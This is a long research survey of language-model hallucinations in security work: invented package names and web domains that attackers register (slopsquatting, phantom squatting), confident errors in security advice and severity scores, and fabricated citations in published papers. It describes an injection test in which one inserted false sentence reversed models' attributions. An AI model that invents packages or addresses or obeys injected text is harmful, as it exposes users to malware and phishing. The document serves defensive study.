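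Spracklen and colleagues tested whether the same false names come back by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and running each one ten more times. The invented name returned every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Asking the same question twice would therefore miss many invented packages, although it would expose most invented papers, which hardly ever recurred in Xu and colleagues' test. Package names probably recur more often because they are shorter. A package name is one to three words joined by a convention, which leaves few plausible candidates for a given task, while a paper title can be worded in many more ways.

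Spracklen and colleagues asked four models directly whether each name in a list was a valid Python package, which worked better than asking twice. Three of the models were right more than 75% of the time about names from code they had generated themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. The lowest rate has not changed in two years. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the strongest.

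That comparison is rough because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models, while Churilov took them from install commands and import lines in the code. Small decisions about what counts can also change the rate considerably. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. The figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted Python's built-in modules as inventions. Retrieval cut the rate to 11.5%.

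Churilov had to correct his own figures for similar reasons. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models had invented. Those versions relied on an old list of packages and treated some correct code as wrong. For example, Python code that imports `yaml` needs a package called PyYAML, so an import name can differ from the package name without any error. In November 2026 Churilov checked every name against the live registries, and the shared list shrank to 104. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (July 2026) accurately reports the 127 that the paper gave at the time, but a model that retrieves the article today could easily repeat that figure as current.

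### False names in the question

In those experiments the model chose the package. The hallucination rate is far higher when the user supplies a false name, as Abdullah and colleagues did with CVE numbers. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematical impossibility, and others for a package or feature that does not exist. A response counted as a hallucination if it went along with the request, even if it included a warning.

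When a request named a nonexistent package, the models accepted it 94% of the time for npm, 87% for Rust and 63% for Python. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising false names. Even models with at least 80 billion parameters accepted 85% of the false npm and Rust names. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, because package names, unlike mathematical limits, are arbitrary facts.

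The answers often included invented supporting detail. When asked about a nonexistent package for cleaning up web content submitted by users, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the 17 models, gave an install command and documented the package's options. It also attributed the package to Microsoft, which gives readers who trust Microsoft less reason to check. In 18% of the hallucinations about false names and features, the model attached the false name to ordinary working code, so the code would run and a check of its packages would find nothing wrong.

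Wording also mattered. Requests that began "For our internal docs", the wording closest to writing reference material, produced hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43 to 44% for those phrased as a casual or a learner's question. Each wording appeared in only about 20 to 30 requests, so the gap of about 21 points could be as small as 8 or as large as 34. A writer who copies a false name from another guide and asks one of these models to document it may well get a full page of invented instructions.

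These models could have been much more cautious. Dasu and colleagues also gave them 91 similar requests that they could fulfil, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. The test did not include the leading commercial models or let models search, so its rates are a poor guide to assistants that can look up a package.

### Invented version numbers

Advisories usually tell readers which version to install, and models invent version numbers too. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* covers about 37,000 recommendations for upgrading real packages. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended nonexistent versions about a quarter of the time. Among newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the best did so about one time in 16.

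Sonatype, which sells a tool for choosing versions, attributes the improvement to caution rather than knowledge, because the share of answers that advised no change rose from about 17% to about 33%. Caution can't explain all of the improvement, because even if every additional "no change" had replaced an invented version, the rate of invented versions would have fallen only from about 25% to about 9%, and it fell to about 6%. Between 93% and 95% of the "no change" answers concerned packages without known vulnerabilities, but the most cautious models still left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in place.

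An invented version of a real package is less dangerous than an invented package, because only the package's owner can publish new versions. The command to install the invented version fails, and the reader still has no fix.

### Web addresses

In June 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting*, the largest test of invented web addresses. The researchers wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and gave them to two small, cheap models from 2025. The answers contained 2.1 million different addresses. Unit 42 classed 809,455 of them, about 37%, as leading to nonexistent domains.

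That rate doesn't describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. A typical prompt was a request for the billing portal of a particular service, whether or not the service had one. The researchers also ignored any answer that contained no address or included an admission of ignorance.

The label "nonexistent domain" also covers three kinds of error. In 49.7% of the 809,455 cases, the model had invented a page on a real site. In another 39.5%, it had put an invented prefix in front of a real domain, such as "billing" before a company's address. Outsiders can't normally register either of these. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses or about 4% of all the addresses in the test, used a domain that nobody owned. Unit 42 nevertheless puts the number of domains open to attackers at about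 250,000. The two figures conflict, because 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains.

The internet security company Netcraft instead tested models, including GPT-4.1, with everyday questions. In one, a user asked for the Wells Fargo login page because a bookmark had stopped working. Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* reports that the models suggested 131 hostnames (the part of an address that identifies the server) for 50 brands. About 34% did not belong to the brand. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* reports that 29% of the hostnames were unregistered, inactive or parked, and the other 5% belonged to unrelated organisations.

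Models can therefore give false addresses without adversarial prompts, though the test was small, used old models and involved no real users. Alger (2025), in *Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models*, takes the result to mean that more than one in three people were sent to the wrong site, but the percentages are shares of the models' suggested hostnames.

Lowering the temperature did little to help in Unit 42's test. The share of addresses that led nowhere was 34.64% at a temperature of 0.1, 32.52% at 0.7 and 43.10% at 1.5. The models often assigned the highest probability to the false address.

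### How a repeated error becomes a hazard

An attacker can ask a model common coding questions, note which nonexistent packages it recommends, and publish malicious code under those names. Anyone who later follows the same advice installs the attacker's code. Researchers call this attack slopsquatting, and Unit 42 calls the equivalent with web domains phantom squatting. The attacker has to predict which name a future answer will contain, so a name is much more useful if the model invents it every time rather than once. A name that several models invent is more useful still, because registering it once reaches the users of all of them.

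Some of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are unavailable, though. Four belong to a section of npm where outsiders can't publish, and PyPI blocks some others. Churilov does not estimate how many remain available.

If a model invents a package name once and an author prints it in a published guide, every reader sees the same false name, including any attacker, even if the model never generates it again. The error is harmless while the name is unregistered, because the install command fails. Once somebody registers the name, the same command works and the guide becomes dangerous, although its text has not changed.

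*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the false package names that small models produced in its tests already exist on PyPI, either as low-quality packages that someone published to occupy the name or as lookalikes of real ones. An editor would therefore have to check not only that a package exists, but also who published it, when, and whether its supposed parent project links to it.

### What attackers have done with the names

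The tests above measure how many names an attacker could use. Churilov also measured how many names people had registered. Of 2,282 names that the models invented in April 2026, someone had registered 25, or roughly 1%, about six months later. At least one of the 25 contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders.

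Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names online for those six months, so he could test whether publicity attracts attackers. People registered about 1% of both the published and the unpublished names, but the sample was too small to detect an increase unless the rate had reached about 10%. He also found that the models still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

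Researchers have shown that people install invented packages. In two cases, the invented name reached documentation before any attacker took it. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such name, huggingface-cli, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, according to the security firm Aikido. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered the other name, react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names. Instructions that mentioned it had already spread to 237 code repositories, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026), and AI agents were still trying to install it every day.

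Xygeni, another security vendor, describes a malicious npm package called unused-imports, a name that models give instead of a real tool's. By early 2026, npm had put the package under a security hold, which replaces the contents with a harmless placeholder, but people were still downloading it about 233 times a week. Xygeni treats these downloads as a sign that the attack was still affecting users. They do show that the false name was still in use, but they did not deliver the malware.

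Unit 42 monitored its list of invented domains and saw attackers register some of them. On March 8, 2026, both of its models invented addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered the domain 23 days later and copied the marketplace there to collect card details. In another case, 51 days passed before a domain hosted a malicious Android app that posed as a postal service's app.

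These cases don't show that the attackers got the names from a model, or that a model sent anyone to the sites. Criminals have long built fake domains by adding words such as "login" or "business" to a brand, and models follow the same patterns. In one of Unit 42's examples, an attacker had been using a false domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates for 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it, which suggests that the attacker chose the name independently. Unit 42 gives no count of victims for any of the cases.

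At least one reference source overstates Unit 42's findings. *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, has a summary labelled "AI generated". The summary presents the findings as attacks "resulting in credential theft and other harms across multiple sectors". Unit 42 had documented sites built to steal credentials, but no theft that began with a model's answer.

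## Controlled tests of security explanations and advice

A security explanation can use correct terms and name only real products and attacks and still contain a false causal step, as the temperature advice in the fictional entry does. Researchers can't check such a step by looking it up, so they need expert judges or tasks with agreed answers. In the test closest to real advice, two leading models from early 2026 made confident errors in 1 to 9% of their answers, depending on the topic. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on explanations of attacks against AI systems.

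### A false step between true statements

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the rest of the computer, even from an operating system that an attacker controls. In Intel's version, SGX, each protected area is called an enclave. Before sending secrets to an enclave, a customer can request remote attestation, in which the processor computes a fingerprint of the enclave's code and signs it.

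Mukherjee (2026), in *Red-Teaming Claude Opus and ChatGPT-based Security Advisors for Trusted Execution Environments*, tested whether models understand the limits of trusted execution environments. One question was whether attestation proves that an enclave's secrets are confidential on a processor vulnerable to attacks like Spectre and Foreshadow. It does not, but "yes" is a plausible answer because attestation shows that the right code is running in a genuine enclave, and an enclave is meant to hide its memory from other software.

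The conclusion does not follow, because Foreshadow does not change the enclave's code, so the fingerprint is the same before and after the attack. Foreshadow makes the processor work briefly with data it should not release, then recovers that data from traces in the processor's cache. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) notes that trusted hardware in general remains open to attacks of this kind. Attestation can also report which security patches a processor has, but that helps only with flaws that the checking service already takes into account. In 2022, some vulnerable machines still passed as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

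An expert tells the true account from the false one by asking what attestation measures and whether the attack changes it. Similarly, under Mukherjee's marking rule, an answer earns full marks for accuracy only if it distinguishes the measurement of the code from the confidentiality of the data. A good answer should also refer the reader to the vendor's advisories for the processor in question.

### Advice on trusted hardware

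Mukherjee put 208 questions to ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each in five wordings and five times per wording, for a total of 5,200 answers per model. Security experts graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong, showed no uncertainty and suggested no way to check it.

| Topic | Questions | ChatGPT-5.2, confident errors | Claude Opus 4.6, confident errors |
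|---|---|---|---|
| How the hardware works | 40 | 3% | 1% |
| Attestation and keys | 36 | 5% | 2% |
| Threat modelling | 32 | 2% | 1% |
| Defences and hardening | 44 | 2% | 8% |
| How attacks work | 32 | 3% | 9% |
| Requests for attack instructions | 24 | 3% | 7% |

These percentages seem to be shares of individual answers, since one question out of 40 would already be 2.5%. Claude was more reliable than the other model on how the hardware works, but less reliable on how to defend it. This is a problem for reference material because readers are more likely to copy a hardening checklist than a description of an enclave.

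Mukherjee also counted a question as failed if any of its 25 answers failed. By that measure, ChatGPT failed 17% of the questions and Claude 14%. If each of ChatGPT's failed questions had produced only one bad answer, its failure rate per answer would be 0.7%. Someone who asks once would rarely see such an error, but a company that reuses the same prompt for hundreds of documents would probably see at least one.

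A set of safeguards cut these rates to 2% and 4%. The largest drop for Claude, from 14% to 7%, came from a filter on dangerous requests, which has little to do with whether an explanation is true. Adding source documents to the prompt then lowered the rate from 13% to 10% for ChatGPT and from 7% to 6% for Claude. Automatic checks on the finished answer helped ChatGPT more. But one example check looks for the attestation mistake itself, so the checks might do worse on mistakes nobody anticipated.

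Asking a second model looks useful. When a question caused one model to make a given type of error, the other made the same error at most 12% of the time.

Some of the paper's statistics can't be right, though. It reports that Claude's average score for threat modelling is 13.92 out of 14, with a standard deviation of 3.33, but scores with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 1.1. The error rates may still be correct, but somebody else needs to reproduce them.

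### Severity scores

A CVSS score summarises an explanation of how an attack works. Whoever assigns it has to decide such things as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a victim has to click on something. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the descriptions from more than 31,000 CVE records and asked them for the eight components of the score. Half of the descriptions were 271 characters or shorter. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

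| Component | What it records | Baseline | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs first | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| User interaction | Whether a victim must do something | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Scope | Whether harm spreads beyond the flawed component | 67.8% | 76.7% |
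| Confidentiality | How much data the attacker can read | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| Integrity | How much data the attacker can alter | 37.3% | 78.1% |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt service | 39.7% | 68.0% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model overall, at 79.0%, and Llama 3.3 was the least accurate, at 65.8%. On attack complexity, five of the models scored below the baseline of always answering "low".

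A single wrong component can change a flaw's severity rating. A flaw scores 9.8, which is critical, if an attacker can easily exploit it over a network, with no account and no help from a victim, and gain full control of the system's data and service. If a model decides that the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score falls to 8.8, which is high, and a company that patches critical flaws first will leave this one for later. The models often confused these two account requirements.

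A full assessment is correct only if all eight components are correct. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, about 15% of records would be fully correct. Mistakes probably cluster on the harder records, so the true share is likely higher, but it can't exceed 68%, the accuracy on availability.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from the descriptions. The models tended to get the same records wrong, and the best way of combining all six raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. If a description doesn't mention whether an attacker needs an account, adding more models won't supply that information. Jafarikhah and colleagues also asked GPT-4o why it had misjudged some records, and its answers cited missing information, ambiguous wording and bias from its training. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its own mistakes may also be plausible but wrong.

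The official answers are uncertain too. In earlier research that Jafarikhah and colleagues cite, 68% of human participants changed their ratings when they scored the same vulnerabilities again. Zhang (2026) reports that a trained model reached an accuracy of 0.73 on severity levels and outperformed human experts. So some of the model answers counted as errors are probably defensible.

Jafarikhah and colleagues left CVE numbers out of the prompts because including them let the models recall the published severity scores, which raised accuracy a lot. A test that included CVE numbers would therefore overstate how well a model judges severity.

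### Descriptions of recent vulnerabilities

*HalluCVE* is a benchmark that measures false statements in what models write about vulnerabilities. It tests five models on 1,000 CVE records from 2022 to 2026, some newer than the models' training data. When asked about the newer records, models made up answers in up to 100% of cases, often with high confidence. This fits Abdullah and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT never flagged the CVE numbers they had fabricated.

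The benchmark's main figure, a Hallucination Index that averaged between 0.48 and 0.82 depending on the model, is harder to interpret because it is based on four automatic signals rather than the share of false sentences. The signals are whether one text logically supports another, how closely the facts match in wording, how a model judges the output, and how much the models disagree. The second signal could flag a true statement in unusual words, and the fourth would miss a false statement that all five models share. The severity test suggests that such shared mistakes are common.

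### Reading threat reports

Threat intelligence is information about who attackers are, which flaws they exploit and how they operate. Much of it comes in long reports that security teams, and increasingly models, condense into database entries. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three models on 350 such reports and found the models inconsistent, overconfident and not good enough on reports of realistic length.

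In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) examined the types of errors models make. Qian asked two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, to list the attacker groups, CVE numbers and techniques in each campaign. The models found most of the correct items but also listed many incorrect ones. GPT-6.1-Sol recovered 90% of the correct CVE numbers, but only about 6% of the numbers it listed were correct.

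Of the wrong numbers, 99.7% appeared somewhere in the report, so almost none were invented. Qian had two other models label a sample of 360 extracted items and weighted it to represent the whole. About 66% of the items were background, such as a flaw that the report mentions but the attackers in this campaign did not use. Another 20% were relevant but missing from the answer key, which lists only the main items, so the 6% is too low. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. These percentages are approximate because models did the labelling. The paper calls them shares of the errors, but they add up to 100% only if the correct items are included.

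An entry based on such output might say that attackers used a vulnerability to break into a company when the report had mentioned it only for comparison. Only the claim of exploitation would be false, since the CVE number, the company and the report would all be real.

The models were also easy to mislead. When Qian inserted one sentence with a false attribution into the reports, the models reversed 95.6 to 100% of their high-confidence judgements across 45 test cases. Even a sentence marked as unrelated led them to link a fake vulnerability to the campaign in up to 26.7% of cases.

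The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, averaging 80 to 90% or more when only 5 to 32% of the items were correct. Repeating the question and comparing the answers worked better. For attacker groups, half of the items that DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated most consistently were correct, compared with 32% overall, so consistency helps an editor decide what to check first.

Putting the steps of an attack in order is closer to explaining it. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) compared models on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model adds wrong items or misses right ones. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the older GPT-4.1 on one campaign (73.0 to 61.5) and lower on another (24.9 to 35.3). The scoring required exact matches, so it penalised correct steps that were phrased differently.

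### Technique numbers

ATT&CK is MITRE's counterpart to ATLAS for attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each technique in either catalogue has a number. In ATLAS, prompt injection is AML.T0051 and training data poisoning is AML.T0020 (*Securing AI Systems*, 2025). Reports cite these numbers so that readers can look up a technique and its defences. If the number is wrong, readers will find the wrong defences.

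*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could identify ATT&CK techniques from records of malware running in an isolated test machine. Of the model's 303 answers, 201 were right, and it missed 53 techniques. Its F1 score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell only to 0.67 when it also had to name the right sub-technique.

An older result, from a preliminary experiment for *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), was much worse. The researchers removed a table of eight techniques from a report on an attacker group, then gave the report to GPT-4. It returned 11 technique numbers, two of which were in the table. The gap between the two results can't be used to measure progress, because this experiment used only one report and the inputs differed.

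No published test seems to measure how well models assign ATLAS numbers. The ATT&CK results may overstate how well models would do on ATLAS, which is younger and has changed quickly. Its spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). A model trained before then could supply their numbers only through retrieval.

### Attacks on AI systems

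No published test seems to measure how accurately models explain prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. The closest is *AIRTBench* (2025), which has models attack AI systems, including by prompt injection and model extraction. A model that succeeds may still be unable to explain why its attack worked, because it could have succeeded by trying many inputs.

Models from late 2026 are also largely untested. GPT-6.1-Sol is the newest model in any of the tests above, and it extracted facts from reports instead of writing explanations. The advice that experts graded came from ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may well do better on trusted hardware, but error rates on AI security could be higher than those Mukherjee found, because knowledge of AI security is less settled.

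### What different kinds of grading measure

A model taking a multiple-choice test only has to recognise the right answer among a few options, but a model writing reference material has to produce the whole explanation, including steps the test would leave out. If each claim in an explanation independently has a 95% chance of being right, an explanation with ten claims is completely right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A model that scores 95% on a quiz could therefore still make an error in about four out of ten such explanations.

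*On LLM Embeddings for Vulnerability Management*, by Talibzade, Bergadano and Drago, summarises a 2024 study in which models sometimes identified a vulnerability correctly but gave a flawed reason for it. A test that marked only the final answer would have missed these reasoning errors. The models also flagged code that developers had already fixed, and changed their answers when someone added spaces or renamed a function.

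Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined eight security benchmarks and found that a single choice in how to run or score a test could change the result by more than 80 percentage points. When the researchers standardised the procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking.

Experts can judge a whole explanation, but they are expensive and have to agree on how strict to be. Mukherjee's graders could give partial marks for a mostly correct answer. *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions* (2025) counts a whole element of a description as a hallucination if any detail in it is fabricated, because one false detail can lead an engineer to the wrong fix. The rules differ enough that the same text can get a high mark under the first and fail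 under the second.

Model judges are cheaper, but the text they are judging can bias their verdicts. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes this problem in reports of new flaws, where an invented precondition may look convincing until someone checks it against the code. Its solution is to have a coding agent build a proof of concept and run it where possible. Running an attack can settle some disputes about mechanisms, including the one about temperature, but only if the attack succeeds. A failed prompt injection proves much less, because a different one might still work.

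## Audits of citations in published papers

Invented references are much rarer in published papers than in controlled tests of models, because authors can check their references before they publish and many find them without a model. In 2025, models had invented well under 1% of the references in most large collections of papers. But a paper has dozens of references, so the share of AI and security papers with at least one invented reference was probably between 1 and 5%. The rate of invented references began to climb steeply in mid-2024. Estimates of it still differ more than tenfold, mainly because some auditors detect far more invented references than others.

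### Counting the excess over a baseline

Because indexes have gaps, any count of unmatched citations includes some real works. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided sorting real works from invented ones by measuring how often citations went unmatched before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, treating that rate as ordinary error, and attributing the later increase to language models. For example, if 0.3% of references were unmatched before the release and 0.7% afterward, their estimate would be 0.4%.

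One audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology. Software looked for each title in two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then discarded references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. The software searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

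Google Scholar sometimes lists a work only because another paper cites it, so an invented reference can create its own entry. Zhao and colleagues therefore accepted a title only if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself or at least three mentions of it elsewhere.

They set out the regression behind the estimate in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*:

U = α + ε_t + γ_v + random error

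U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The term γ_v adjusts for the journal or conference that the reference names, because indexes cover some of them badly. The term ε_t is the excess rate of unmatched references in month t over November 2022. Multiplying it by that month's number of references gives the estimated number of invented references. On arXiv in August 2025, the excess was 0.39% and the estimate was 3,353, which implies about 860,000 references in total.

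The excess that month was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. For all of 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections. Their data ended in August, so they projected the last four months from an exponential growth curve. They estimated from a 10% sample of papers that PubMed Central accounted for nearly two thirds of the August total. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports a compatible estimate from a separate analysis by *Nature*, which suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

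An increase in unmatched citations could have other causes, such as indexing delays. A paper from August 2025 is likely to cite work from that summer, which the databases may not have listed yet. To test the estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all cited in papers from mid-2025. In all four collections, the share that did not exist matched the regression estimate within the sampling error, which was as much as 10 percentage points either way. Even with that error, indexing delays can't explain most of the increase if the searches were thorough.

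The hand check shows that the works don't exist, but it doesn't establish that a model invented them. The evidence for that is correlational. The excess was higher in arXiv subfields with more machine-written text (r = 0.44) and in individual papers with more of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise began 18 months after ChatGPT's release because models had gained search and research tools by then. This fits poorly with the controlled tests, in which working search prevented most invented references. A simpler explanation is that more authors had started asking models for references, often without search.

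Most invented references appear in otherwise ordinary papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large ones. A well-known name in a reference does not show that the work exists. When the listed author of an invented work shared a name with a real researcher in the field, that researcher had published about 69% more papers than authors named in genuine references.

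### Checking flagged citations by hand

Xu and colleagues, who tested 13 models and found the 60% rate for cryptography and security, also audited published papers. They collected 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025 from four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and four security conferences. They ran the papers' 2,199,409 citations through the title-matching program they had used on the models' references, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for the flagged works, checking each at least twice.

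Most of the flagged citations were false alarms. The assistants found that 1,301 of the works were real and 490 were websites, code repositories or other non-academic sources. They classed the other 739 citations as invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 pointed to a real work but had wrong details, usually the title. The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

| Conference | Papers, 2020–2025 | Papers with an invalid citation | Share |
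|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS | 702 | 18 | 2.56% |
| ACM CCS | 1,756 | 20 | 1.14% |
| USENIX Security | 1,915 | 11 | 0.57% |
| IEEE S&P | 1,073 | 6 | 0.56% |
| All four security conferences | 5,446 | 55 | 1.01% |
| All four AI conferences | 50,935 | 549 | 1.08% |

NDSS has the highest rate of the eight conferences, but only 18 of its papers are affected, so the underlying rate could be from about 1.6% to 4.0%. One conference out of eight will also often stand out by chance. The counts are too small to show that NDSS authors are less careful than others.

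In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid citation. In 2025 the share was 1.61%, which is 81% above the earlier average of 0.89%. Zhao and colleagues would subtract that average, which leaves an excess of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 105 of the roughly 235 affected papers in 2025. The other 130 or so, more than half, may contain only the kinds of errors that authors made before language models were common.

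### Errors that no language model made

One of the untraceable citations appears in a 2022 USENIX Security paper published months before ChatGPT's release. The citation attributes "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" to a 2021 systems conference, but Xu and colleagues searched the conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. Another untraceable work, on detecting malicious hardware with thermal maps, appears only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues suspect that some such works are internal or restricted documents.

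Some citation errors also come from software that exports references. Sixteen of the AI papers cite AugMix, a real method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where AI conferences host submissions and reviews. An author who copied the citation from there would have an invalid citation without having used a model.

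Other cases look much more like a model's work. A 2025 NeurIPS paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. The work doesn't exist, and the names and journal are generic. But most cases are less obvious, and Xu and colleagues do not claim to know which of the 603 untraceable citations came from models.

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), posted in September 2026 ahead of its conference, examined 113,588 references in 5,225 computing education papers published since 2021. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if the reference contained provably false information, such as page numbers that no paper in the named volume has. Software and an initial review narrowed these to 464 suspicious references, and searches by hand confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers that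 all date from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

Of the 30 faulty references from computing education, only 13 were completely invented. The other 17 had the title of a real work but at least some false authors. Zhao's and Xu's audits compare only titles, so they would miss these errors. Zhao and colleagues consider such errors a minor problem and cite *Trends in LLM-generated citations on arXiv*, in which the computer security researcher Florian Tramèr counted arXiv references. Thirty cases are too few to settle the matter, but they agree with the controlled tests, in which models got author lists wrong far more often than journals or years.

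### Language research and medicine

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers: 20 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the latest of these conferences, had the highest rate, at 3.70%. In EMNLP's main track, 3.3% of papers were affected, so the problem was not confined to workshops.

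These figures are minimums, because the researchers checked only references that mentioned arXiv or a language technology conference, and they were cautious about doubtful cases. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but they confirmed an invented reference in only one in ten. About 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with all ten papers that had nine or more flags.

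In medicine, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, relying partly on AI to identify fabricated references. They published the results in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found slightly more than 4,000 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025 and reached one in 277 among papers from early 2026, up to about the middle of February. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which readers often use as reference works, than in other papers.

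The upward trend is more credible than the level. The team left out references without a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could include an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The team also measured how many of its detections were correct but not how many invented references it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacks considerable detail about its AI-assisted method.

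### Why the estimates differ

Sakai and colleagues found a median of 39 references per paper. If each reference independently had a 0.39% chance of being invented, the arXiv rate for August 2025, about 14% of papers would contain at least one invented reference (1 − 0.9961³⁹). Xu and colleagues found untraceable citations in only 0.86% of papers. They found 603 such citations among 2.2 million, or 0.027%, about one-fourteenth of the arXiv estimate.

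Part of the gap comes from combining several years of papers. Only about a quarter of the papers that Xu and colleagues audited are from 2025, and many of those were already under review by the time the arXiv rate reached 0.39%. But even in 2025, only 1.61% of papers had an invalid citation of any kind, so most of the gap remains.

If invented references cluster in the same papers, fewer papers are affected, but the rate per reference stays the same. At a rate of 0.39%, a paper with 39 references contains 0.15 invented references on average. If every affected paper had three, about 5% of papers would be affected instead of 14%. Some clustering does occur. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), who chaired conference programmes, describe submissions in which every reference in one or more paragraphs was invented. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, however, 89% of the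 affected papers had only one invalid citation.

The choice of venue probably matters more. The eight conferences are selective and attract experienced teams, while arXiv posts papers without peer review and has many first-time authors. However, computing papers on arXiv have a higher excess than those in physics or mathematics, which should narrow the gap.

The estimates probably differ mainly because the methods miss different numbers of invented references. They differ just as widely when auditors examine the same collection. PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so at the 0.27% excess that Zhao and colleagues estimated, about 13% of papers would contain an invented reference if errors were independent. The *Lancet* team found one in 0.22% of papers from 2025. Clustering of errors within papers could explain some of this sixtyfold difference, but hardly most of it.

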